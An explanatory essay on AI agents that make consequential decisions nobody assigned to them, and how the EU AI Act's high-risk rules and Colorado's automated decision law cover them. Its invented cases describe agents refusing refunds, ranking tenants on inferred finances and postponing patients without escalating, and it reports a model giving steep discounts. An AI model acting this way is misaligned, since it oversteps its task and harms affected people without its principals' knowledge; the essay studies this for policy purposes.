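# AI agents that make consequential decisions nobody assigned to them

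## How a broad instruction becomes a decision about a person

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through several steps and acts through tools such as email, databases or payment systems. Businesses use agents to answer customers, sort inboxes, book travel and write software. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent sends the email or moves the appointment, checks what happened, and continues until it has met the goal or run out of things to try. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), published by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four UK regulators, similarly defines an agent as any service that takes in data, makes decisions and carries out actions, which excludes systems that only look things up.

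The European Union's main law on AI, the 2024 AI Act, does not define "agent." In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission considers agents covered by the Act's general definition of an AI system, but describes its thinking about them as preliminary.

### Steps, tools and roles

Most agents are built around a large language model, the kind of program that also runs chatbots. The agent's software gives the model a goal, a list of the tools it may use and the latest information. The model writes the next step, such as a search of the order database. The software carries out that step and returns the result to the model, which then writes another. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), by Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, gives an office example. An agent detects a trip in an employee's calendar. Without being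 asked, it contacts hotels, checks the exchange rate, transport routes, weather and news, picks an itinerary, buys the tickets and sends the employee the plan.

In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) identify five traits of these systems. An agent splits a goal into subtasks, uses outside tools, completes intermediate steps without asking for approval of each one, changes things outside itself, and adjusts its plan to the results. They regard the use of outside tools as the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own.

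Much of an agent's usefulness comes from working out steps that its instructions leave out. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), noted in a January 2026 report on agents that researchers have begun to measure "underspecification", meaning how far an agent can achieve a goal without being told how. An agent that does well on this measure makes more of the choices itself.

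Several parties shape those choices. A model provider trains the language model. The agent's provider, which US laws usually call the developer, builds a product around the model and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer is the organisation or person that uses the agent under its own authority, such as a shop or a clinic. The user types the instruction and is often one of the deployer's staff. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that model providers have the technical expertise, while the companies further down the chain know where the agent works and what people use it for. The affected person, the one the agent makes a decision about, is usually outside the chain and may not know that an agent was involved.

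### Three invented cases

The cases below are invented, but they involve ordinary jobs. Nannini and colleagues list refunds, inbox sorting and clinic scheduling among the tasks agents commonly perform.

A shop that sells household appliances tells its support agent to "clear the queue and hold down costs". The agent can read support tickets, look up orders, search the returns policy, send email and issue refunds. It opens a ticket from a customer whose fridge stopped working after seven weeks. It finds the order and a policy page that allows returns within thirty days and, further down, gives staff discretion over faulty goods. Either a refund or a refusal would close the ticket, but a refund would add to costs. The agent sends a polite refusal, marks the ticket as solved and opens the next one. By evening it has cleared the queue and refused refunds to nineteen customers.

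A landlord with one flat to let tells an inbox agent to "arrange viewings with good prospects". The agent can read and send email and write to the landlord's calendar. Sixty people have written. The landlord has not explained what a good prospect is, so the agent infers criteria from the messages, such as a stated salary, a permanent job and a tidy covering note. It ranks the sixty, offers the eight free slots to the top eight, and reports that it has filled the calendar. The other fifty-two applicants hear nothing, including one who had explained that housing benefit would pay part of the rent.

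A clinic tells its scheduling agent to "cut missed appointments". The agent can read attendance records, change the appointment book and send text messages. It finds that patients who have missed two appointments are the most likely to miss another, so it moves their appointments back five weeks, texts them the new dates, and gives their early slots to patients who haven't missed any. Missed appointments fall that month, partly because the patients most likely to miss one no longer have appointments then. Some of the patients it moved had missed earlier visits because they work shifts or were too ill to travel.

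All three agents followed their instructions and made consequential decisions. A consequential decision is a decision, ordering, delay or refusal that materially affects a person's access to something important. Some laws, including Colorado's, define the term more narrowly. How large an effect must be to count as material is open to argument. The AEPD applies to agents a test that European data protection authorities adopted in 2017. Under that test, a decision counts if it can significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, if its effect is prolonged or permanent, or if it leads to exclusion or discrimination. A five-week wait for a doctor could well meet that standard, and so could losing the chance of a flat. The shop's case is harder because the same agent handles the price of a fridge, which matters a good deal to a household with no spare money, and the price of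 a replacement shelf, which almost never does.

The shop, the landlord and the clinic all thought they were delegating office work. An undesignated decision is a consequential decision an agent makes that nobody identified as one when assigning the task.

A human receptionist with the same instructions might have done the same things. The AEPD advises organisations to begin by imagining that an office assistant or an outside firm is doing the agent's work, and asking what data protection law would require of them. This is sensible advice, but the comparison has limits. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that agents are less predictable than employees, because their decisions do not come from the same mental processes as a person's, and that reliable information about how and why an agent reached a decision is not available. Agents also work faster. A receptionist who starts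 pushing back patients with poor records will probably mention it to somebody before it has affected a hundred patients. The AEPD warns that in systems of several agents, a biased decision can repeat over thousands of runs before anyone detects it.

### How decisions go undesignated

Sometimes nobody foresaw the decision. Arbel and colleagues (2026) write in *How to Count AIs* that agents working on long tasks make "innumerable decisions that no human conceives of, reviews, or ratifies". The manager who typed "cut missed appointments" may have been thinking of reminder texts. In a real case described by Gardhouse and colleagues, the AI company Anthropic told its model Claude to run an office vending machine at a profit, and Claude gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. Decisions are even harder to foresee when an organisation records its purposes vaguely. One new risk of agents,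 according to the ICO, is that organisations will define their purposes for using personal information too broadly, in order to leave room for open-ended tasks. A purpose such as "patient administration" covers both a reminder and a five-week postponement.

In other cases the provider's terms prohibit the use. Nannini and colleagues say that a company selling a general-purpose agent platform, which cannot predict what its customers will do with it, has two options. It can restrict the platform's purpose by contract and by technical means, for example by excluding employment, credit and health care, or it must design for the strictest rules that any foreseeable use would attract. Suppose the terms of the landlord's email assistant forbid using it to select tenants. The provider then doesn't consider itself responsible for tenant selection, while the landlord, who thinks of the job as email,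 doesn't think the clause applies. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that under EU draft guidelines of May 2026, a disclaimer alone would have no effect if the provider's own materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

Sorting, delaying and not replying are easy to overlook because they do not look like decisions. The clinic's patients received a new date, and most of the landlord's applicants received no reply. Nannini and colleagues list a personal assistant that "prioritises" and "archives" email, which is subject to little more than the AI Act's transparency duties and data protection law. They also list a recruitment agent that "ranks candidates", which falls under the Act's heaviest requirements. But sorting sixty emails from would-be tenants is much the same operation as ranking sixty job applicants. Silence also leaves people with nothing to challenge. The DRCF expects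 that people may find it difficult to contest an agent's refusal of a refund, though the shop's customer at least has an email to dispute. An applicant who hears nothing does not know that a ranking took place, and neither does the landlord, who sees only a full calendar.

A decision can also be hard to see because it is spread across many small steps. The shop's agent might tag a complaint as low priority on Monday, leave low-priority tickets until last on Tuesday, and on Friday close every ticket that has been inactive for three days. It doesn't refuse the customer anything at any single step. Several agents can also share the steps. The OECD, in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is and does?*, reserves the phrase "agentic AI" for systems in which multiple coordinated agents divide a task among themselves. The clinic could run one agent that scores attendance records,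 another that fills the appointment book to minimise predicted gaps, and a third that sends the texts. Each does a routine job, but together they postpone a sick person's appointment by five weeks. The DRCF, writing mainly about agents that might collude in markets, warns that a network of agents can cause harm even when every agent in it appears benign, which makes the harm hard to detect and attribute. If different companies supply the parts, the result is what Gardhouse and colleagues call the many-hands problem: responsibility for managing the risk is split among the companies, and duties to disclose information do not reunite it.

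### Triggers

Any of these decisions may carry legal duties, depending on the trigger, which is the fact that places a system or its user under a duty. That duty might be to assess risks beforehand, tell people about a decision, let them appeal, or compensate them. Legislatures are choosing triggers quickly. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *Mapping AI Policy* that US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150.

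Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, calls a legal definition over-inclusive when it covers cases that do not need regulating, given the law's aim, and under-inclusive when it omits cases that do. Suppose a legislature wants to protect people who are looking for a home. A trigger that covers software sold for tenant screening would miss the landlord's email assistant. A trigger that covers any AI that ranks or filters messages would include the assistant, but also every spam filter in the country. The narrow trigger would leave the fifty-two applicants unprotected. The broad one would cause harm that is harder to picture. Small firms would pay for assessments of harmless software, and people would lose useful tools because providers withdrew them.

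Schuett also says a definition should be practicable, meaning that people can easily tell from information they normally have whether it applies to them. Agents make this difficult. For example, nobody could have reported the ranking before the landlord's agent opened the inbox, because it didn't exist yet.

There are three competing ways to decide when rules apply to an AI system. Under a use-based trigger, they apply when the provider intends the system for a listed kind of decision, as in the EU's high-risk rules, or when the deployer actually uses it for one. Under a capability-based trigger, they apply when an agent has the tools, permissions and independence to make such decisions, regardless of what anyone intends it to do. Under a result-based trigger, they apply when a decision has wrongly harmed or disadvantaged someone, regardless of the system's purpose.

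Supporters of the different triggers disagree in large part about what anyone can know in advance. Those who favor use-based triggers assume that providers and deployers can identify a system's sensitive uses before it runs, and will do so honestly. If so, the law can leave meeting summaries alone and concentrate on hiring and housing. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt this because they think an agent's risks depend on its surroundings, tools and permissions, and may have little connection with its stated purpose. That is a reason to look at capability, but they also object to tests that measure only the underlying model, since the same model may underlie both a harmless agent and a risky one. Result-based triggers require no forecast, but they come too late to help an applicant who has already been refused a flat, unless the prospect of liability made the landlord or the provider more careful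 beforehand.

Supporters also disagree about who the rules should apply to. Curl and Rozenshtein hold that a rule works best when it targets the actor best placed to prevent the harm, and warn that rules become less precise the further they are from the point of use. In the landlord's case, that actor could be the provider, who knows what the product can do, or the landlord, who knows that the emails come from people who need a home. Some proposals avoid this question. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that laws on the most advanced AI cover large developers as companies, whatever their particular models or uses. California and New York have passed laws of this type. Gardhouse and colleagues object that such laws may miss risks from capable agents that smaller firms build or deploy, and the seller of an inbox assistant may well be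 one of those firms.

The agent itself might also identify the decision. The DRCF recommends clear thresholds for when an agent must seek human approval. Pausing to pass a decision to a human is called escalation. The landlord's agent could have asked what "good" meant before it ranked sixty people. If agents escalated reliably, deployers would learn about sensitive uses in time to act on them, and the case for use-based triggers would be much stronger. But people would soon stop using an agent that also asked them about every newsletter.

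## Coverage by intended purpose: the EU's high-risk rules

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Office software becomes high-risk mainly when its provider intends it for a use on a fixed list. The provider has to classify the system before putting it on the market, and so before it has affected anyone.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, released for comment on 19 May 2026, gives the fullest account of how to apply the test. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. But the national authorities that enforce the Act will probably use the guidelines as a starting point.

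### Why decide before sale

Most of the duties on high-risk systems do little good unless the provider performs them early. The provider must assess and reduce the system's risks, check its training data, write technical documentation, design the system so that people can oversee it, and test its accuracy and security. Suppose a company builds software that scores applications for social housing, and the software gives lower scores to people who have moved often. If tests reveal the fault before release, the company can fix it in a few weeks. If nobody finds it until two years later, thousands of families will have waited longer than they should have, and most of them will never know why. A court can award money to the few who sue, but it can't undo the delay.

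The provider is also the only party able to do much of this work. A council that buys the software can watch its results, but it did not choose the training data and probably cannot inspect it. The provider can also tell whether the rules apply, because it knows what it is building and how it plans to sell it. That classification holds across the EU, so the company can sell the same product in every member state.

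A list of uses also keeps the regulatory burden small. The Act's drafters selected a limited number of uses and left other systems alone, including most of those in sensitive areas such as education and employment. Anyone who prefers to regulate agents by capability has to explain how to treat the many capable agents used for tasks such as writing newsletters and booking travel.

This approach assumes that a provider can name the sensitive use before the sale. The provider of a CV-screening product can, but the assumption is much less safe for a general-purpose AI system, which is built on a general-purpose model and can serve many purposes.

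### From purpose to high-risk status

Article 6 of the Act sets out two ways for an AI system to qualify as high-risk. Article 6(1) covers AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, where the product needs an outside safety check, as some medical devices do. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, and an office agent would normally have to qualify under this provision.

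Both routes depend on the system's intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of use. Under the definition, the evidence of this purpose is the provider's instructions, promotional and sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The definition does not list customers' actual use of the system as evidence.

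Article 3(13) separately defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. A person can misuse a product in this sense by giving it an ordinary task that its provider did not intend. Providers of high-risk systems must plan for such misuse when they manage risks, but even easily foreseen misuse does not make a system high-risk.

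Annex III names eight areas: biometrics; critical infrastructure; education; employment; essential private and public services; law enforcement; migration and border control; and justice and democratic processes. It covers only the uses listed under each area. In paragraph 65 of the draft guidelines, the European Commission describes these lists as exhaustive, so an authority cannot add a use because it resembles a listed one. The Commission can amend the lists through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and must review them every year.

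Having a human make the final decision does not change the classification either. According to paragraph 70, classification depends only on whether the intended purpose includes a listed use, and human approval does not change that purpose. Human oversight is one of the duties that high-risk status brings, so it would be odd if a provider could avoid those duties by offering it. This matters for agents because they commonly include an approval button. A recruitment agent that waits for a manager to click "confirm" on its ranking is as high-risk as one that doesn't wait.

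Article 6(3) lets a provider treat a system as not high-risk, even though its purpose is on the list, if the system meets any one of four conditions. The Commission interprets these conditions narrowly.

| Condition in Article 6(3) | Example that qualifies | What rules it out |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Scoring or ranking, or marking material as more or less useful |
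| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed document | Producing a substantially different result |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Checking an office's old eligibility decisions for inconsistency | Proposing outcomes in live cases |
| Preparatory task | Pointing a benefits officer to the relevant legal provisions | Evaluating a particular case or recommending its outcome |

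The first row comes closest to what an inbox agent does. The European Commission gives the example of software that files visa documents into fixed folders and marks exact duplicates. This software can use the exemption as long as it does not rank or hide documents in a way that evaluates them, or suggest what to do next. An agent that puts sixty messages in a folder called "viewings" is filing them, but one that puts eight of them at the top is also ranking them.

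A system on the list that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions in Article 6(3). Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their economic situation, health, reliability or behaviour. The landlord's agent judged applicants by salary and job, and the clinic's agent predicted which patients would miss appointments. Both were profiling, so both would be high-risk if their intended purposes were on the list.

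Providers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies. They must write down their reasons before selling the system and register it in an EU database. Authorities can check the assessment and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules, though this doesn't guarantee that companies classify their systems honestly.

### What is a general agent for?

Most cases involving general agents depend on two paragraphs of the draft guidelines. Paragraph 77 restates the basic rule that a system cannot be high-risk under Annex III if its intended purpose, as the provider defines it, includes no listed use. Under paragraph 12, the European Commission would treat the intended purpose as including high-risk uses if the provider's materials present the system as useful across many contexts and functions, and do not consistently limit it or exclude those uses. This applies particularly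 when the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do. An exclusion in the terms of service does not help a provider whose marketing promotes the excluded use.

The two paragraphs are compatible in principle, since paragraph 12 covers how to find the intended purpose and paragraph 77 covers what follows from it. But how they apply to the landlord's email assistant may depend on how its provider sold it.

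If the provider advertises "an assistant for any inbox and any business" and excludes nothing, the assistant is high-risk under paragraph 12, because people choose tenants, screen job applicants and assess borrowers by email. It is still high-risk if the terms of service forbid such uses but the website carries a testimonial from a letting agent who found "the right tenant in an afternoon". It falls outside the high-risk rules under paragraph 77 if every document the provider issues rules out assessing people for housing, credit or work, and the advertisements show only newsletters and meetings. In all three cases, the landlord could type the same instruction and get the same eight viewings.

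Paragraph 12 is also hard to reconcile with the text of the Act. Article 3(12) refers to a use "specified" in the provider's information, and a provider could argue that a brochure that never mentions tenants does not specify tenant selection. A fair reply is that a company selling a product for every use has specified every use. Foreseeability is a harder problem, because the Act applies it to misuse, which is by definition outside the intended purpose, while paragraph 12 uses it to decide what the intended purpose includes. The two would be consistent if a foreseeable use counted as intended until the provider consistently excluded it, and as misuse after that. But then a provider could move a use from one category to the other by rewriting its documents, without changing the software.

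Providers can draw another argument from a more recent law. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July that amends the AI Act, adds a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, covers providers if producing such material is the system's intended purpose. It also covers them if the system's design or capabilities make the material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and they have no adequate safeguards against it. Legislators would hardly have needed this second condition if a system's intended purpose already included foreseeable outcomes, and they added no such condition to the high-risk rules. A court might therefore conclude that paragraph 12 goes further than the Act allows. The ban does show, however,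 that EU lawmakers can write a rule that covers outputs nobody intended.

If the courts accept paragraph 12, a general agent that its provider sells for any purpose would presumably take on all the listed uses in hiring, credit, public benefits and education. In discussing credit scoring, the European Commission writes that a provider whose system has several purposes need only show compliance for the high-risk one. This does little to help a provider that has said its product is for everything.

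Nannini and colleagues say such a company can either restrict the product or design it for the strictest rules. Restricting it is far cheaper, so most providers will presumably do that. Under paragraph 12, the provider should describe the limits clearly, concretely and coherently in all its materials, but the paragraph does not mention technical barriers. A well-drafted sentence in the manual mainly protects the provider, whereas an assistant that stopped when it detected that it was comparing would-be tenants would protect the applicants.

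Gardhouse and colleagues object that an agent's stated purpose is a poor guide to its risks, and their objection is strongest here. The landlord's assistant could shut people out of a flat once it had access to the calendar as well as the inbox, and no sales document recorded that. Paragraph 12 partly answers the objection by taking capabilities into account, but only for providers that have not excluded the use. Makers of general-purpose models have separate duties, whatever the purpose of the systems built on them, but those duties apply to the model and not to the landlord's assistant.

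The draft guidelines are stricter about tasks that several agents share. Paragraph 75 treats AI systems as one system if their combined purpose or joint outputs shape a decision about a person, so a provider cannot escape the rules by splitting a product into parts that look harmless. The Commission expressly includes agents that coordinate through linked actions. Paragraph 90 adds that a component of such a combination does not qualify for an Article 6(3) exemption. Read literally, this denies the exemption to any component of an interconnected agentic system, which is probably broader than the Commission intends.

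If the clinic divides its scheduling among three agents, the authority would treat them as one system under paragraph 75 and look at the postponed appointment rather than at three routine jobs. This removes one way a decision can go unnoticed. But the linked actions must together serve "an intended high-risk purpose". If nobody intended the three agents to decide who sees a doctor first, the combined system still has no listed purpose.

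### The three cases

Annex III does not list refunds, returns or complaints about goods, so the shop's agent would stay outside the high-risk rules even if its provider advertised it as a tool for refusing customers' requests. Some more serious decisions are also left out. Point 5(c) of the Annex covers AI that assesses risk or sets prices for life and health insurance, but the European Commission's draft guidelines exclude the handling of claims. A system that decides whether a health insurance claim is valid, or how much to pay, is therefore not high-risk under that point. The shop's agent could become high-risk if it began offering some customers payment by instalments based on how they had paid in the past, because evaluating a person's creditworthiness is a listed use.

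The landlord's case is closer, but point 5(a) does not cover it. That point covers systems that public authorities, or others acting on their behalf, use to decide who is eligible for essential public benefits and services. One of the European Commission's examples is a system that ranks applicants for social housing by income, household size, age, employment status and location. The landlord's agent did something similar, but a private landlord letting a flat on the open market is not acting for a public authority.

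Point 5(b) covers systems intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, and it applies to private parties as well. The Commission counts housing among the essential private services that such an evaluation can give or deny someone access to. It defines the evaluation broadly, as an assessment of a person's ability and willingness to meet their payment obligations, and adds that a score may be a number, a ranking or a label. An agent that puts applicants with a stated salary and a permanent job at the top of a list is at least partly ranking them by their ability to pay the rent. The applicant on housing benefit probably lost a viewing for that reason. The ranking therefore arguably falls within point 5(b), but whether the rules apply depends on the email assistant's intended purpose, and so on how its provider described it.

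Choosing tenants is not in itself a use listed in Annex III. An agent sold specifically to pick tenants for private landlords would seem to fall outside the annex if it ignored applicants' finances and judged them by the tone of their covering notes. Discrimination law might still apply, but the AI Act's duties to test and document would not.

The draft guidelines classify a system that prioritises patients in an emergency department as high-risk under point 5(d), even if it makes no clinical assessment. They place a system that schedules medical appointments outside point 5(d), because scheduling isn't one of the uses listed there and, in the European Commission's words, "does not relate to life-threatening emergencies". The clinic bought a scheduling agent, which therefore appears to fall outside point 5(d).

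But the agent also decided which patients could wait. Suppose it began to rank patients by need, reading their messages for symptoms and giving early appointments to those who seemed most ill. In an ordinary clinic this would still not be emergency triage, so point 5(d) would probably not cover it, but two other provisions might. If the clinic is part of a public health service, point 5(a) could apply. It covers systems that decide on eligibility for health care or grant, reduce or revoke it. The Commission's examples under that point include a system that shares out limited hours of home care among people already entitled to it. In another example, about unemployment support, the Commission treats an effect on the timing of access as significant. A five-week delay to a doctor's appointment is fairly similar to both, although an agent that moves appointments without assessing entitlement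 fits the wording of point 5(a) less well. And if the provider intends the ranking to serve a medical purpose, the software may be a medical device, which could make it high-risk under Article 6(1).

All of these provisions require that someone intended the use. They also come closer to covering an agent that ranks patients by medical need than to covering one that ranks them by past attendance and pushes back those who were too ill to travel. This is strange, because many people would consider medical need the fairest basis for rationing appointments. If the clinic is private, point 5(a) does not apply, and neither agent is likely to be covered unless it counts as a medical device.

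### When the use changes after the sale

Under Article 25(1) of the Act, a deployer or anyone else takes on a provider's duties by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes so. This last rule expressly covers general-purpose AI systems. A landlord who bought an email assistant for newsletters and used it to score applicants' finances would become the provider of a high-risk system, with the associated testing and documentation duties.

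The Digital Omnibus left those three situations unchanged but changed their legal consequences. Under the new Article 25(2), the original provider stops being the provider of that specific system. It must still help the new provider, including by handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. But the European Parliament and Council kept an exception under which an original provider doesn't have to cooperate or hand over documents if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

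A firm exclusion clause therefore keeps the assistant out of the high-risk category and frees the original provider from having to help a customer who ignores the clause. The landlord would have to assess the risks of software he did not write and cannot inspect. In practice, he would stop using the software for tenants or, more probably, never find out that he had this duty.

Article 25 also assumes that somebody changed the purpose. The landlord asked for viewings with good prospects and did not set out to score anyone's finances; the agent supplied the criteria. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by the European regulation think tank CERRE, warns operators to anticipate when a modification will bring new obligations, and acknowledges that the intended purpose of agentic systems can be harder to discern. That is good advice for a company planning a new use, but it is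 difficult to follow when the agent finds the new use by itself.

On a strict reading, nobody has modified the system's intended purpose, because Article 3(12) ties that purpose to the provider's own information, which has not changed since the sale. The agent cannot hold legal duties, and the landlord only typed an ordinary request. This reading leaves the applicants without protection under the high-risk rules and favours whoever gives the vaguest instructions.

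On a broader reading, a deployer changes the purpose by giving an instruction that the agent cannot carry out without a listed use. This reading fits the landlord's case reasonably well. With sixty applicants for eight slots, somebody had to choose, and by using the word "good" the landlord left that choice to the agent. The reading fits the clinic's case less well, because reminder texts alone might have cut missed appointments and the instruction did not call for moving patients.

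A compromise may be to ask whether the deployer knew what its agent was doing. In the first week the clinic has no idea. By the second month a receptionist has noticed that the same patients keep moving to later dates, and the manager, pleased with the figures, lets it continue. At that point the clinic has adopted the use as its own, and it seems reasonable to say that it has changed the agent's purpose. But this test rewards deployers who do not look at their agents' logs. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which would be the natural place to address such drift.

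The paper *Boiling the Frog* takes the simpler position that the duties fall on the provider of the general agent. For an agent sold without limits, paragraph 12 leads to the same result. The agent's intended purpose included tenant selection all along, so there was no ordinary system for the landlord to change, and Article 25 does not apply. A good practical reason to prefer this outcome is that the provider can test an agent against thousands of vague instructions, while a landlord with one flat cannot. The position is much harder to defend when the provider has properly excluded the use, because paragraph 77 then releases the provider and Article 25 may not reach the deployer. An undesignated decision can then leave neither of them with the duties.

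Other laws may still apply, such as Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, regardless of what the provider intended. The Commission could also propose adding private tenant selection or the ordering of medical appointments to the AI Act's high-risk list. That would help with products sold for those uses, but not with an email assistant whose provider has ruled them out.

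### When the rules apply

No high-risk duties apply yet to any of these systems. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules for Annex III uses will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards the Act relies on, which covers quality management, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research briefing updated that month.

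The guidelines are unfinished too. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from a company that sells compliance software, reports that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026. The final version does not appear to have come out by early December, so paragraph 12 could still change.

The Act gives a grace period to high-risk systems that reach the market before a cut-off date. The Omnibus explains that this period also covers later copies of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. A significant change in design ends it, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. For agents, the grace period will depend heavily on what counts as a change in design. Replacing the underlying language model might well qualify, but an agent's design does not change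 when it starts ranking tenants because a customer phrased a request differently.

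## Coverage by actual use: Colorado, California and data protection law

The landlord's email assistant began screening tenants when it ranked sixty messages, regardless of how it was marketed. If a law applies according to actual use, legal duties begin at that point. Such a law covers the agent when it chooses who may view a flat, but not when it books the landlord's dental appointment.

There are good reasons to regulate agents by their actual use. Someone who loses the chance of a home is harmed in the same way whether the landlord bought "tenant screening" or "inbox help". A provider cannot remove a decision from the law's scope by rewriting a manual, and a firm that uses a very capable agent only for newsletters has no duties under it. The duties fall mainly on the deployer, which knows who the affected people are, can write to them and can reverse the decision. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines,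 Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) similarly describes Colorado's new law as a shift of focus from the technology to its real-world outcomes.

The drawback of coverage by actual use is that nobody has to test the software before selling it. The law can only ensure that people are told about the decision, get reasons for it and have someone review it.

### Colorado's test

Colorado's 2024 AI act included risk-management programmes, impact assessments and a duty of reasonable care, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*, a law firm's briefing. The act never took effect. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces it with lighter duties of notice, explanation and human review for decisions from 1 January 2027. The bill went from introduction on 1 May to the governor's signature on 14 May, according to its official record,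 the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

The act applies to automated decision-making technology (ADMT), which processes personal data and computes an output, such as a ranking or recommendation, that helps make a decision about someone. An agent that reads email from named people and acts on it will normally qualify, but the duties arise only when the technology materially influences a consequential decision.

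Colorado defines a consequential decision as a "decision, determination, or action" that relates to a person's access to, eligibility for or selection for something in a covered domain. The seven domains are education, employment, residential leases and purchases, financial or lending services, insurance, health care, and essential government services. The word "action" suits agents well, because sending an invitation or moving an appointment is an action even if nobody thought of it as a decision. The applicants who got no reply are a harder case, since silence is hardly an action, but ranking someone ninth when there are only eight viewings is at least a determination.

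The act excludes "low-stakes or routine decisions", such as routine scheduling, customer service triage and workflow management, but only if they "do not materially influence" eligibility, selection, pricing or access in a covered domain. The clinic and the shop may therefore not be exempt, even though the list of examples seems to cover them. The more natural reading is that scheduling counts as routine only when it does not affect access. Texting reminders would then be routine, but pushing a sick patient back five weeks would not.

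Colorado also exempts tools that an individual uses "solely" to summarise, organise, draft or route information for human review. This exemption could cover an assistant that put sixty messages in a folder for the landlord to read, but not one that writes to eight applicants and books them in, because no human reviews anything before the other fifty-two lose their chance. A related exclusion for summarising tools ends once the system produces a score or ranking that influences the outcome. The advocacy groups EPIC, Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay asked the state to confirm that this also applies to ChatGPT in *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026).

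An output materially influences a decision if it is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome. Under the 2024 act, the output only had to assist the decision and be capable of altering it. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*, written about an earlier proposal that used the same phrase, describes "materially influence" as a stricter standard.

An agent acting alone easily meets that threshold, because its output is the decision. The debate in Colorado is mainly about people who take advice from AI. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two possible standards. Under the stricter one, a deployer could dismiss an output as minimal only if its effect was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". Under the looser one, it could do so whenever the output was not a substantial factor. Both presume influence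 if a ranking or score concerns the person, matches the outcome, and either reaches the decision-maker or filters what the decision-maker sees. In the view of Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, the looser standard would make it easier for businesses to escape the law.

The department has since adopted the looser standard in a revised draft of 6 October, according to the US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). Crenshaw objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, since it applies even to a trained reviewer who reaches the software's conclusion independently. The objection is fair in the reviewer's case, though she can rebut the presumption by showing what other information she studied. The landlord could not do that, because he studied nothing. The stricter August standard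 might have helped him more, because it let deployers argue that the decision-maker never viewed the output, and he saw only a full calendar.

### An exemption written for chatbots

The landlord has a better defence elsewhere in the Colorado act, which exempts technology that communicates with consumers in natural language to give information, make recommendations, answer questions or generate "other content". The exemption applies only if nobody marketed, configured or intended the technology for use in a consequential decision, and an acceptable use policy prohibits using its content in one.

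This makes sense for a chatbot, because a person has to act on its text and a policy addressed to that person may help. But the landlord's agent acts on its own ranking, and the user, who could have followed the policy, never sees that ranking.

A provider could still claim the exemption by arguing that emails are natural language and that everything a language model does, including its instruction to the calendar, is generated content. The narrower reading is more convincing because "other content" comes at the end of a list of things a chatbot does for the person it is talking to. Ranking applicants without telling them is very different from answering their questions, and refunding money or changing appointments fits the list even less well.

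If the courts prefer the broad reading, the exemption will cover undesignated decisions most readily. A landlord who asks the assistant for "good prospects" without much thought keeps the exemption, but one who sets it up to screen tenants loses it because he configured the tool for that use. The act requires only that a policy exist, so a provider could qualify with a prohibition it never enforces. A provider's paperwork would then matter almost as much in Colorado as it does under the EU's intended-purpose test. Legislators could prevent this by withdrawing the exemption whenever the tool carries out the decision itself.

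### What the deployer owes

If the exemption doesn't apply and the landlord's flat is in Denver, he must give notice before using the agent to choose among applicants. Within thirty days of a rejection, he must send the applicant a plain-language description of the decision and the agent's part in it, and explain how to find out more and what rights they have. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would also require specific reasons. Citing "internal standards" would not be enough, and he would have to identify any inference behind the refusal and the personal data it came from.

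This would be much better for the applicant on housing benefit than being told nothing. She would learn that the agent had treated her benefit as a sign that she might not pay. She could correct factual errors, though not the agent's opinions or predictions. She could also ask for meaningful human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained, consider the primary evidence, have authority to change the decision and not simply default to the agent's output. But the landlord may well have let the flat to someone else by then, and the act does not require him to hold it for her.

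The shop's refusals probably fall outside the act, because household appliances are not in a covered domain. The August draft's definition of a financial service includes "transmitting or exchanging funds" and instalment plans. A shop that returns a payment is not really selling a money-transfer service, even though the refund moves money. The act would apply if the agent refused a customer an instalment plan.

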